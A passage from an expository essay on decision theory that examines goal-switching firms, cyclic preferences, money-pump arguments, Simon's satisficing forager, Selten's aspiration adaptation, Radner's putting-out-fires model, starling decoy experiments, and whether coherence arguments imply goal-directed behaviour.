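The difference lies in how much of one goal the firm gives up to improve the other. In the losing run, expediting lowers cost control by 1.5 points for each point of delivery it adds, while economising adds only two-thirds of a point of cost control for each point of delivery it gives up. Expediting is therefore justified only if a point of delivery is worth at least 1.5 points of cost control, and economising only if it is worth no more than two-thirds of a point. A turn-taking firm never notices this conflict because it ignores each remedy's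 effect on the other goal.

The firm with the worst-shortfall rule does look ahead, so it refuses to expedite at (9, 10). If it starts at (5, 10), it stops after one move, at (7, 7), because either remedy would leave a shortfall of 6. It misses its targets but avoids the downward spiral, and it can still turn to whichever goal is furthest behind.

So the case against goal switching is a case against local rationality. Business strategies can go wrong in this way without anyone trying to exploit the company. *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems* (Morecroft, 1983) describes a strategy whose policies were each meant to be rational but together produced a result nobody expected or wanted.

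### Ignoring small differences

Some agents have cyclic preferences for a reason unrelated to aspiration levels. The best-known example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. A department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs, which can be scored from 1 to 3 on salary and on rank.

| Job | Salary score | Rank score |
|---|---|---|
| Full professor at $5,000 | 1 | 3 |
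| Associate professor at $5,500 | 2 | 2 |
| Assistant professor at $6,000 | 3 | 1 |

Mr. S. scores each job on salary and rank, written as (salary, rank). When two jobs' salary scores differ by more than 1, he chooses by salary, and otherwise he chooses by rank. So he prefers (1, 3) to (2, 2) and (2, 2) to (3, 1), both on rank. But he prefers (3, 1) to (1, 3), because it pays $1,000 more, a difference of 2 points.

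Rules of this sort are called lexicographic semiorders. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) define them using an ordered list of criteria and a fixed threshold. The agent goes down the list until it finds a criterion on which two options differ by more than the threshold, and that criterion alone decides. This is more sensible than a strict lexicographic ranking in that it ignores small differences. Manzini and Mariotti point out that hardly anyone whose main concern is price would turn down a house in a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

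A fixed aspiration level doesn't produce such a cycle if the agent applies the same test to every option. Suppose Mr. S. first checks whether a job's salary score reaches 2, and compares ranks only if both jobs pass or both fail. He would rank the associate professorship first, the assistant professorship second and the full professorship last. If he required a score of 3, the order would be assistant, full, associate. Neither order has a cycle, because whether a job passes doesn't depend on the job it is compared with. With a threshold on differences, the middle salary is close enough to both of the others, but those two aren't close enough to each other. The turn-taking firm also has fixed aspiration levels, but which of them it tests first depends on where it is.

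The threshold rule may cause no trouble when all the options are available at once. Manzini and Mariotti study agents that apply each criterion in turn and discard any option that another beats by more than the threshold. If Mr. S. were offered all three contracts at once, he would first discard the full professorship because of its salary, then choose the associate professorship over the assistant one because of its rank. His preferences form a cycle only when the offers come in pairs.

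The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such rules in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He observed that most explanations of cyclic choices involve attention moving from one attribute to another, so that the agent ignores something relevant each time. But he also showed that an agent can have a cycle even when it takes everything into account. Suppose Mr. S. counts each step in rank as 1.5 points and squares the number of steps in salary. One step in salary then counts for 1 point, less than the 1.5 for one step in rank, while two steps in salary count for 4, more than the 3 for two steps in rank. This gives the same cycle as before, although both attributes count in every comparison. When an agent adds up differences on three or more attributes, cycles are ruled out only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. The agent then chooses as it would if it gave each option its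 own score.

Tversky tested the threshold rule with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5, and the chance rose by 1 in 24 from each gamble to the next while the prize fell by 25 cents. The odds appeared as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky picked eight of 18 Harvard students because their early answers suggested the pattern he was looking for, then gave them each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of choices between the first gamble and the last. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

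It is less clear how common cyclic preferences are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of such preferences. Birnbaum (2010) found in four new studies that very few people showed the cycle predicted by one version of the threshold rule. Tversky had chosen his participants and gambles to produce cycles, so his experiment is not evidence that most people have them.

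Tversky also doubted that his participants were irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually gives a good enough answer. The shortcut can fail when someone designs the choices to exploit it, as Tversky did in his experiment and a car salesman might. In another of his examples, a buyer agrees to one accessory after another until a $2,089 car costs $2,593, but would never have paid $504 for all of them together.

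### The money-pump argument

In the classic argument against cyclic preferences, someone who knows about Mr. S.'s preferences exploits them. In Gustafsson's version, a dean first offers Mr. S. the full professorship. He pays $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a final $20 to get the full professorship back. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

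Davidson and colleagues told a similar story about a department head who takes bribes, but they may not have meant it as an argument about exploitation. Gustafsson suggests they were only illustrating that whichever job Mr. S. takes, he would rather have another. They explicitly argued that his preferences leave him with no rational choice, since a rational choice is one to which he prefers no alternative.

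According to Gustafsson, a money-pump argument has to show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must also know in advance what offers are coming, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. A single payment is enough. If the dean made the first two exchanges free and charged a penny for the last, the preferences would be just as irrational, though whether such losses would ruin a firm depends on their size.

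The argument works only if the agent is willing to give something up to get what it prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another would still prefer it if it came with some small loss. If no loss is small enough, a small chance of a loss can be used instead. The turn-taking firm easily meets this condition, since it will accept almost any loss in the goal it is ignoring.

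The simplest form of the argument also assumes that the agent judges each offer as if it were the last. Foresight, memory or competition between traders may protect an agent, although Gustafsson has versions of the argument that work against agents with foresight.

Mr. S. could object that being a full professor after paying $60 in bribes is different from being one without paying any, so he never went in a circle. Gustafsson replies that if any difference in history made an outcome new, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them.

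Finally, the argument assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each choice could come from a consistent ranking that lasts only a moment. They thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, with choices as evidence of it. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about two of the jobs along the way, they would withdraw the charge of irrationality.

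The turn-taking firm differs most from Mr. S. on this assumption. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship whichever he has. The firm would move from (9, 10) to (11, 7), but at (11, 7) it would also accept a move straight back, because that raises cost control from 7 to 10. Which of the two it prefers depends on which it has. So the firm doesn't have one fixed set of cyclic preferences, and the classic argument doesn't apply to it directly.

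But the firm still loses by its own standards. At (8, 9) it would move to (9, 10), and at (9, 10) it would refuse to move directly to (8, 9), yet it accepts two remedies that together take it there. A defender of the firm can say that its preferences change with its condition, but would still have to explain why it should keep accepting changes that leave it worse off on both goals.

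## The view that no utility function is needed

Herbert Simon, Reinhard Selten and Roy Radner judged a way of choosing by whether an agent that uses it will stay alive, stay solvent or keep its goals at an acceptable level. They did not require the agent's choices to fit a single ranking. By this standard, an agent can do well without a utility function as long as it has enough time to look after each of its goals in turn.

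### Simon's organism in a maze

Simon set out this view in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, a 1956 paper about an animal looking for food. He wanted to know how simply an animal could choose and still survive. The animal can store a limited amount of energy. It rests when it has enough and explores when its store runs low. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* describes the level at which it stops exploring as an aspiration level. Because the animal can see only a short distance, it wanders until food comes into view and then heads straight for it.

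A year later Simon turned the model into a short story, which appears in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. Hugo lives alone in a castle with innumerable rooms. Each room has four or five exits with one-way glass doors, through which he can see five or six rooms ahead. A few rooms have a table laid with food. When Hugo is hungry, he looks through each door for a table. If he sees one, he walks to it. Otherwise he goes through one of the doors and looks again. Crossing a room takes him almost ten minutes. According to his diary, he spends eight to ten hours a day asleep, about three looking for food, two eating and the other ten doing nothing much.

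Simon remarks that Hugo could have estimated how common the tables are if he had known more mathematics. Suppose each room has 4 exits and Hugo can see 5 rooms ahead. With each move, 4⁵ = 1,024 new rooms come into view. If one room in 4,000 has a table, the chance that none of the new rooms has one is (1 − 1/4,000)^1,024, or about 0.77, so he has a 23% chance of seeing a table on each move. On average he will see one after four or five moves, which take about 45 minutes, and he then needs another 50 minutes to reach it. Two meals a day would take a little over three hours of walking, which matches his diary.

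Simon calculated the risk of starvation in the same way. Let p be the fraction of rooms with food, n the number of new rooms that come into view with each move, v the number of rooms ahead that Hugo can see, and H the number of rooms he can cross before he starves. Once he has seen a table he needs v moves to reach it, so he has H − v moves in which to see one. The probability that he fails is

(1 − p)^(n × (H − v))

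If Hugo can walk for ten hours after he gets hungry, H is 60 and the risk is less than one in a million per meal. Each extra hour he can last cuts the risk by more than three-quarters. But if he could see only 4 rooms ahead, the risk would be nearly 3% per meal, and he would probably starve within a month. His safety depends on the castle, his eyesight and his stamina, and he never has to rank anything.

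Better eyesight may sometimes shorten an animal's life, though. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) simulates animals that use more energy the further away they can detect food. When their detection range is very short, a small increase makes them die sooner.

Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, object that Simon treats vision like a camera that records whatever is in range, even though what an animal notices depends on the kind of animal it is. The survival calculation can allow for food that Hugo overlooks, because missing half the tables has the same effect as halving their number, but it can't explain how he knows that a table means food, which Simon assumes.

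Simon's paper also covered animals with several needs. Suppose Hugo also needs water, and finds it in different rooms from his food. He could look for whichever is running low, and his ten idle hours leave plenty of time for a second search. He would have to start looking early enough that one need could wait while he dealt with the other. But he would never have to decide how much water a meal is worth, which is the kind of rate a utility function supplies. Simon therefore saw no reason to postulate one.

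Hugo's idle time plays the same role as slack in Cyert and March's firm. Later in the story he develops a taste for French bread and spends more of his day looking for it. If he insisted on French bread and only half the tables had it, two meals would take him about four and a half hours of walking, which he can easily spare. With enough new tastes, he would run out of spare time and have to start giving some of them up.

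### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

Selten developed a theory of how an agent sets its targets when it can't have everything, and published the first version with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. In his lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), he argues that people can't be expected to have consistent preferences and probabilities, because checking a set of them for consistency is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

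The argument works for probabilities of logically connected events but is too strong for preferences between definite situations. The sorting procedure behind the no-cycle test finds any cycle in time roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. The difficulty is the number of situations to compare. A firm with ten goals, each measured on a 20-level scale, would have to rank about 10 trillion situations.

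In Selten's theory, the agent has several goal variables, such as profit and market share, and never combines them into a total. It has an aspiration level for each variable and an urgency order that determines which aspiration it would most like to raise. This order can change as the aspirations change. The agent doesn't know in advance which combinations of levels it can achieve, but it can find out about any particular one, as a chief executive might by asking the departments.

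If the current combination of aspirations is feasible, the agent tries to raise the most urgent one by one step. If it can't, it tries the next most urgent, and so on. When it can't raise any of them, it stops and carries out the plan it has reached. If the current combination isn't feasible, the agent lowers its aspiration on one goal, which Selten calls the retreat variable, until it reaches a feasible combination. Then it tries to raise its aspirations again.

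Suppose the firm that wants fast delivery (D) and low cost (C) has too few vans to raise delivery above 9, and its two scores can't total more than 19. The goal with the lower aspiration is more urgent, and delivery comes first in a tie. The firm starts by aiming for 8 on each.

| Current aspirations (D, C) | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | (9, 8), feasible | |
| (9, 8) | (9, 9), feasible | |
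| (9, 9) | (10, 9), infeasible | (9, 10), feasible |
| (9, 10) | (10, 10), infeasible | (9, 11), infeasible |

Selten's firm settles at (9, 10), where the turn-taking firm would expedite and give up some cost control. Selten's firm raises one aspiration only if it can keep the others where they are, and lowers one only when it can't reach that target. As long as its options stay the same, its own remedies can't make it do worse on both goals.

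But the firm may end up at a different point for no good reason. Suppose it is at (9, 10) when a van breaks down, and delivery can't exceed 8 for one period. If delivery is the retreat variable, the firm drops to (8, 10) and then raises cost control to reach (8, 11). When the van is back, the firm's goals and options are the same as before the breakdown, but it stays at (8, 11) because it can't achieve (9, 11) or (8, 12).

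A firm with a full utility function would work out which of these it preferred. Selten says that an agent following the theory does not try to. Like the veto firm, such an agent has incomplete preferences, so an accident can decide where it ends up.

### Experiments on aspiration adaptation

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, tested the theory on 63 people, who each ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Their pay depended on total profit. The participants knew which variables affected which others and where there were delays, but not how large the effects were. They could choose goals from a list that included profit, product quality and brand awareness, and set an aspiration level for each. The computer then told them whether the combination was feasible and whether they could improve on it.

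The theory makes a prediction for each answer the computer could give. If the combination is feasible but can be improved, the participant should raise exactly one aspiration. If it is infeasible, they should lower exactly one. If it is feasible and can't be improved, they should go ahead. Selten scored these predictions by subtracting the proportion of all possible changes that the theory allowed from the proportion of predictions that were right, so a theory that allowed every change would score zero. The predictions scored well compared with those in other experiments.

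In 92% of cases, participants settled on more than one goal. Those who more often tracked profit, quality and brand awareness together earned more, as did those who changed their goals less often. The most successful participant tracked all three in every period and earned over 94% of the maximum possible profit. These are correlations, and someone who understands the market well might both choose better goals and have less reason to change them.

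Selten's lecture also describes an experiment in which participants ran a financial institution in a world with rare but severe crises. They knew that at least one crisis was very likely, but not how many of their loans would default when it came. One group set goals, such as the highest default rate that the institution could survive. The other group chose investments directly. As quiet periods went by, the second group took on more and more risk, although they had learned nothing new about crises. The first group's risk stayed steadier.

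The comparison suggests that separate goals can protect people from a particular mistake, but it is weaker evidence that people have no utility function. In the monopoly everyone was paid for total profit, so quality and brand awareness were means to one end, as in March and Simon's hierarchy of goals. The software also prompted people to enter goals and aspiration levels, which made it easy to act as the theory describes.

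Selten (2008), in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, reports that many participants reached a nearly steady state in which their aspirations hardly changed. A few then broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable steady state. The firm at (8, 11) would have to break them too to find out whether (9, 10) was better.

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2009), in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, studied 98 programs that students had written to solve two problems. In the first, 41 programs shopped for a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to a store cost 15. The best strategy is to buy as soon as a price is below 789, however many stores are left. The programs spent about 830 on average, around 5% more than the best strategy would.

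About 30 of the 41 programs bought at once if they found a price below some threshold, but after a fixed number of stores they settled for the cheapest price they had seen. Rosenfeld and Kraus compare this to Selten's retreat. But the best strategy also uses a fixed aspiration level. Radner (1975), in *Satisficing*, had already noted that the mathematics of optimal search sometimes leads to such a level, though not in some fairly simple problems. So a person who stops at "good enough" may still be maximising. Most of the students went wrong by lowering their standard during the search.

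In the second problem, 57 programs set a price and a quality for a monopolist's product over 50 periods. They earned 32% less than the optimum on average, though the best came within 5% of it. Rosenfeld and Kraus conclude that about 77% of the programs used elements of Selten's theory, mainly because they dealt with one variable before the other and stopped when the result seemed good enough.

That figure is weak evidence about goal switching. It includes about 22 programs that searched for a good value of only one variable and set the other by a fixed formula. Only about 5 went back and forth between price and quality. The three judges who classified the programs also disagreed. One counted 9 programs that searched for a price and then a quality, while another counted 23. Moreover, price and quality are things the firm controls, whereas Selten's theory is about the goals the firm uses them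 to pursue.

### Radner's model of putting out fires

These experiments don't measure how well an agent does in the long run if it keeps switching to whichever goal is failing. Radner worked this out mathematically. He thought it was often bad psychology to assume that a single ranking resolves conflicts between a person's goals. People may instead switch their attention and effort between goals, with results that "do not appear to be transitive".

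His simplest case is a manager with one activity, who behaves like a thermostat. The activity's performance rises by η (eta) per period on average when the manager works on it, and falls by ξ (xi) on average when she doesn't. She rests until performance has fallen by a set amount, then works until it is back to its old level or above. If she works a fraction a of the time, performance grows on average by

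aη − (1 − a)ξ

per period. If this is positive, the chance that performance ever falls to zero shrinks exponentially as its starting level rises.

Most managers have several activities and can work on only one at a time. Radner formalized the common habit of attending only to whatever is giving the most trouble, known as putting out fires. In the model, the manager works each period on the activity with the lowest performance. If several are tied for lowest, she stays with the one she was working on, or takes the first on a fixed list if she wasn't working on any of them. Changes in an activity's performance are random and independent, and depend only on whether she is working on it.

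If she spends a fraction aᵢ of her time on activity i, it grows on average by

aᵢηᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)ξᵢ = aᵢ(ηᵢ + ξᵢ) − ξᵢ

Under putting out fires, every activity that isn't doomed to fall behind grows at the same long-run rate, because a straggler gets all her effort until it catches up. Radner proved that this happens to every activity whenever the common rate, g, is positive. Setting the expression above equal to g gives

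aᵢ = (g + ξᵢ) / (ηᵢ + ξᵢ)

These fractions must add up to 1, since she always works on exactly one activity. Adding them up and solving for g gives

g = (1 − Σ ξᵢ/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ)) / Σ 1/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ)

where Σ means the sum over all activities. Each term ξᵢ/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ) is the fraction of her time that it takes just to keep activity i from declining. Everything can grow only if these fractions add up to less than 1.

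Suppose there are two activities, each of which gains 3 with attention and loses 2 without it. Each needs 2/5 of her time to stay level, so the formula gives g = (1 − 4/5) / (2/5) = 0.5. This matches a direct calculation, since she spends half her time on each activity, and half of 3 minus half of 2 is 0.5. If the activities gain 2 and lose 3 instead, g = (1 − 6/5) / (2/5) = −0.5, and both decline. Radner's result still applies, because with two activities the formula holds even when g is negative.

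A manager who can cope with two activities may fail with three. Suppose each activity gains 3 in every hour she spends on it and loses 2 in every hour she doesn't. Each then needs 2/5 of her time to stay level, so two need 4/5 of her time and three need 6/5.

Radner counted the manager as surviving if every activity's performance stays above zero forever. His main result is that if any rule gives her a positive chance of survival, putting out fires does too. No rule can do so unless g is positive. The result assumes that every activity starts above zero and that a neglected activity has some chance of not declining in a given period. Radner developed the analysis with Michael Rothschild, and their paper *On the allocation of effort* (1975) treats the problem at length.

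### Other ways to divide the time

A manager could also survive by giving each activity a fixed share of her time, but she would need to know which shares work. Suppose delivery gains 4 with attention and loses 1 without it, while cost control gains 2 and loses 2. If she puts out fires instead, both grow by 2/3 per period, and she ends up spending a third of her time on delivery and two-thirds on cost control. She doesn't have to calculate these shares or know the four rates.

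If she split her time equally, delivery would grow by 1.5 per period and cost control wouldn't grow at all. Because cost control would fluctuate randomly with no upward trend, it would eventually hit zero. If she keeps the shares fixed, she has a chance of survival only if delivery gets more than a fifth of her time but less than half. She would do even worse by always working on whichever activity was performing best, since the other would decline.

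Putting out fires looks worse when switching takes time. Suppose that the two activities in the earlier example always gain exactly 3 points in a period when the manager works on them and lose exactly 2 when she doesn't, and that every switch takes a period in which she improves neither. If she puts out fires, she works for two periods between switches, and each activity loses 1 point every three periods on average. If she works on each for ten periods before switching, each gains 6 points every 22 periods.

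The longer spells turn decline into growth, but each activity falls by 24 points while it waits for attention and could reach zero if it starts too low. Like Hugo, the manager needs a store that lasts while she deals with something else.

*Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort* (Seshadri and Shapira, 2001) extends Radner's model to a manager whose routine tasks interrupt a long-term project. The routine tasks must keep returning to an acceptable level, and the project must improve at a target rate. When interruptions carry no penalty, she can meet both requirements if and only if the routine tasks leave enough time to stop the project declining and to improve it at that rate.

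For example, suppose two routine tasks each need 30% of her time. The project gains 0.5 in each period she works on it and loses 0.1 in each period she doesn't, and she wants it to gain 0.1 per period on average. She then needs to spend (0.1 + 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1), or a third, of her time on the project, which fits within the 40% left over from the routine tasks.

Seshadri and Shapira show that when the condition holds, she can also improve the routine tasks very slowly, so that they almost never reach a critical level. This makes her free time more predictable. That matters when she needs time to get back into the project after an interruption, because a short stretch of free time may end before she has done so. In that case, the choice of rule strongly affects how much her free time varies, so a rule that keeps the routine tasks under control may still be bad for the project.

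They also use a looser standard than Radner's. Routine tasks may fall below their acceptable levels, as long as the expected time to bring them all back up stays within a fixed limit. This suits most business goals better than survival does, since a company can recover from a week of late orders.

### What survival leaves out

Radner's result that putting out fires gives the manager a positive chance of survival doesn't show that it is the safest rule, since 99% and one in a thousand are both positive chances. Putting out fires can even leave the lowest score lower than it would have been if she had worked on something else. Suppose delivery is at 8 and each period gains 1 if she works on it and loses 1 if she doesn't, while cost control is at 9 and gains 6 or loses 4. Putting out fires means working on delivery, which leads to scores of (9, 5). Working on cost control would have led to (7,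 15), where the lower score is 7 instead of 5.

Survival also doesn't measure how much the manager achieves. In the earlier example with unequal rates, putting out fires raises the two scores by a total of 4/3 per period. She could raise the total by 2 per period by working only on delivery, but cost control would soon reach zero. Someone who cared about both survival and total performance would have to decide how much risk to accept for faster growth, and Radner's model doesn't specify that trade-off. The model also doesn't include rivals who might grow faster.

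The biggest obstacle to using Radner's result in defence of the turn-taking firm is that the firm and Radner's manager lose ground for different reasons. Suppose two activities each gain exactly 2 with attention and lose exactly 3 without it. A manager who starts at (10, 10) and puts out fires goes to (12, 7) and then to (9, 9). This looks just like the turn-taking firm's losing run, in which each pair of remedies took a point off both goals. But Radner's manager has no better option. Doing nothing for two periods would leave her at (4, 4), and no other way of dividing her time would let her survive either.

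Expediting was a harmful remedy that the turn-taking firm could have refused. Radner's manager has no such remedy, because her work on one activity harms another only by taking up her time.

Real firms have both problems. Equipment wears out and customers leave while managers are busy elsewhere, and some remedies for late orders also raise costs. Radner's result supports switching attention to the failing goal, but not accepting every remedy for it.

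## When preferences change with the agent's condition and aspirations

At (9, 10) the turn-taking firm wants to move to (10, 9), and at (10, 9) it wants to move back. A defender could compare it to someone who wants dinner at seven but, having eaten, no longer wants it at nine. That person's ranking may have stayed the same all evening, because dinner when hungry and dinner when full are different outcomes. Similarly, a point of delivery may be a different outcome when delivery is short than when it isn't.

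The three views diverge here because they differ on what may count as part of an outcome. If the agent's condition counts, a single utility function can fit much more behaviour. If everything counts, any behaviour fits some utility function, so saying that one exists is no longer informative.

### Two senses of state-dependent utility

"State-dependent utility" can mean that a thing's value depends on the state of the world or on the agent's own condition. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and a meal is worth more to a hungry agent. In both cases, an economist can keep a single ranking by ranking combinations of a thing and a state, such as an umbrella on a wet day or a meal on an empty stomach.

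The two senses differ in whether the agent's choices can change the state. Taking an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but eating removes hunger, so an agent's condition can change over a series of choices. An observer who ignores those changes may see a preference cycle where there is none. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who, without being inconsistent, prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later.

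This defence doesn't help the turn-taking firm, at least while its aspiration levels stay fixed. A description of the dishes leaves out the diner's hunger, but D and C determine the firm's whole condition, which consists of its shortfalls and the goal it is attending to. So when the firm goes from (9, 10) to (10, 9) and back, both its performance and its condition return to what they were.

The arrows in the no-cycle test stand only for moves the agent accepts, and the firm chose both moves in its cycle. The diner's condition also cycles, since she will be hungry again tomorrow, but she doesn't become hungry by accepting a move that someone offers her.

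### Hungry starlings

Schuck-Paim and colleagues asked whether hunger could explain some of the apparent inconsistency in animals' choices. Economists expect the choice between two options not to depend on whether a third, worse option is available, but several experiments had found that animals break this rule. Unlike people, animals can't be told what the options are and have to learn by trying them. If the third option provides a lot of food, the animals that try it will also be less hungry.

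In the experiment, European starlings pecked coloured keys to get food. Two main options offered the same amount of food per second of waiting, and two "decoys" offered half as much. A 60-second pause followed every reward. The amounts and delays in the table come from Schuck-Paim and colleagues, and the last column includes the pause.

| Option | Food units | Delay | Units per second of delay | Units per second overall |
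|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The slow decoy provides four times as much food over a session as the small one, so a bird that trains with it is better fed, even though the two decoys look equally poor if only the delay counts.

The first experiment had no decoys. Ten birds chose between the large and the quick reward, and received as much free food as one decoy or the other would have supplied. They generally preferred the large reward, and more strongly when the free food was scarce (p < 0.01). Hunger alone could therefore shift their choices.

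Twelve other birds then trained with the decoys themselves. Six received no correction for the difference in food, and again tended to favour the large reward more when they trained with the small decoy (p = 0.06). The other six got extra food that made their total intake the same with either decoy, and the difference in preference disappeared (p = 0.68).

The researchers also compared choices between two options with choices among three. In the uncorrected group, the decoy seemed to change the birds' preferences when the comparison mixed sessions with different amounts of food. When the comparison used only sessions with the same decoy, so that the birds were equally well fed, adding the decoy made no significant difference.

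The groups were small, and finding no effect in six birds is weak evidence that there isn't one. The researchers also tested the two groups separately, so they didn't show directly that the extra food changed the decoy's effect. The experiment without decoys is stronger evidence because only the food differed. But none of these birds had cyclic preferences. The results concern how often the birds chose each option, so they show only that the effects of hunger can look like one kind of inconsistency.

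Hunger might also explain some earlier findings. In one experiment, hummingbirds chose between two artificial flowers that supplied 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second, and favoured the richer one more when a third flower supplying 59.5 was available. If the birds used the first two equally and then spent a fifth of their visits on the third, their average intake would fall from about 87 to 81 joules per second, which might have made them hungrier and so more likely to choose the richer flower. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggested this explanation but said it needed further analysis, and they did not claim that hunger explains every such result. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* lists reports of decoy effects in species including slime moulds, honeybees and dogs.

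Later work on starlings complicated the explanation. In *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) describe birds that learned about one key while hungry and another while well fed. When both keys delivered food after the same delay, the birds preferred the one they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. Pigeons, fish and grasshoppers gave similar results.

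So a utility function that takes the bird's present hunger as an input would make the wrong prediction here. It would need to include how hungry the bird was when it learned about each key. The 2004 experiment could not separate the effects of present hunger and hunger during learning, because those birds learned and chose under the same feeding regime.

Including past hunger in the utility function still isn't enough. In another experiment, starlings encountered two keys that gave the same food after the same 10-second delay, one alongside a faster key and the other alongside a slower key. They later preferred the one they had encountered alongside the slower key. A utility function that fits these birds has to include the alternatives available when they were learning.

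### A utility function for any behaviour

Each of these additions is reasonable, but together they make much of the bird's past part of the outcome. If an outcome can include the agent's whole past, every agent has a utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah summed up the objection as "All behavior can be rationalized as EU [expected utility] maximization". He was disputing that theorems about consistent choice show that advanced AI systems must pursue goals.

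For the turn-taking firm, the construction gives the history one point for every move that follows the turn-taking rule and no points for any other move. By this measure, the losing run that took the firm down to (0, 1) in 18 moves scores 18 out of 18.

A firm that looked ahead would break the rule now if doing so let it follow the rule many more times later and collect more points. To prevent this, the function can give one point to any complete history in which the firm never breaks the rule, and zero to every other history. With that change, the method works for any agent whose behaviour follows a definite rule. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches.

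Nobody can use a function of this kind to predict what the firm will do, because they would have to know what it will do before they could write the function down. If the firm had economised whenever delivery was short, another function would have fitted that behaviour equally well.

If D and C each run from 0 to 20, there are 441 situations and 97,020 pairs of them. A utility function over situations replaces those 97,020 comparisons with 441 numbers, so an observer who knows some of the firm's choices can work out others. But a firm that chooses between two remedies 20 times has over a million possible histories, and the observer can't use its choices in one to work out how it would rank the rest. A utility function over histories therefore doesn't summarise the firm's behaviour, and is longer than the rule it was meant to explain.

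### Deciding in advance what counts

One reply is that the agent's choices aren't the only evidence of what it wants. AI Impacts argues that consistency constrains behaviour in combination with an agent's inner preferences, even if it rules out no behaviour by itself. If the firm's managers want fast delivery and low cost, a function that gives (0, 1) the maximum score isn't their utility function, however well it fits their choices. AI Impacts also argues that knowing an agent is consistent can make some kinds of behaviour more likely.

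This reply works for managers who can explain what they want, but it is harder to apply to starlings, or to a firm whose departments want different things and where no individual holds the firm's preferences.

Another reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. Wentworth and David Lorell do this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, where only the state of the world at some final time has value, so the agent can take any route there but can't value the route for its own sake.

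For the firm, this means that only D and C at the end of the year count. With two moves left at (9, 10), the firm could do nothing and finish there. Instead it expedites and economises, and finishes at (8, 9), so it must rank (8, 9) at least as high as (9, 10). But if it had one move left at (8, 9) and were offered the free software that adds a point to both goals, it would accept and finish at (9, 10), so it must also rank (9, 10) at least as high as (8, 9). The firm must therefore rank the two equally, although (9, 10) is better on both goals.

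The restriction leaves three loopholes. First, if the firm were indifferent between all final situations, anything it did would be optimal. A claim with any content must therefore say that the firm strictly prefers some of them, such as those with better delivery and lower cost. Second, if only one route leads to each final situation, any route the firm takes can pass for the best way of getting there. The restriction has force only when different routes lead to the same final situation. Third, if the final situation includes a record of every remedy used, no two routes lead to the same one, so the record must be left out.

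Many agents also have to care about more than the end of the year. Customers want their orders on time in March as well as in December, and Simon's Hugo has to eat throughout the year. A utility function could account for this by adding up a monthly score for delivery and cost, for example, as long as the scoring is settled before anyone looks at the choices.

A looser test counts two outcomes as different if the difference could reasonably matter to the agent. One example is Gustafsson's rule that two outcomes are the same whenever a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them. Such a test can take manners into account. Schuck-Paim and colleagues mention a guest who takes an apple when there are plenty but takes a mango when only one apple is left, because taking the last one would be rude. The apple is physically the same, but most people would accept that the outcome is different.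 The weakness of the test is that the two sides may disagree about what is reasonable. Someone who already thinks the turn-taking firm is sensible could say that solving today's problem is worth something in itself.

The starling experiment avoided most of these difficulties. The researchers named the feature that was supposed to matter, how much the birds had eaten, and could measure it without looking at the birds' choices. They knew from the experiment without decoys which way hunger would shift those choices. They then predicted that the decoy's effect would vanish if they equalised the food, a prediction that could have failed. Anyone who claims that a utility function fits a goal-switching firm should make the claim testable in the same way, by specifying which features of the firm's situation count and identifying some move that the firm would refuse.

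If only delivery and cost count, the turn-taking firm has no stable utility function, because its choices form a cycle. Someone defending the firm by adding another feature needs one that delivery and cost don't already determine. Aspiration levels meet this requirement once they start to change.

### Aspirations that follow results

Cyert and March didn't think that aspiration levels stay fixed. In their theory, a firm updates each one by mixing three things:

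new aspiration = a × old aspiration + b × own latest result + c × latest result of comparable firms

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. A firm with a large a changes its standards slowly, a firm with a large b soon gets used to its own results, and a firm with a large c judges itself by others.

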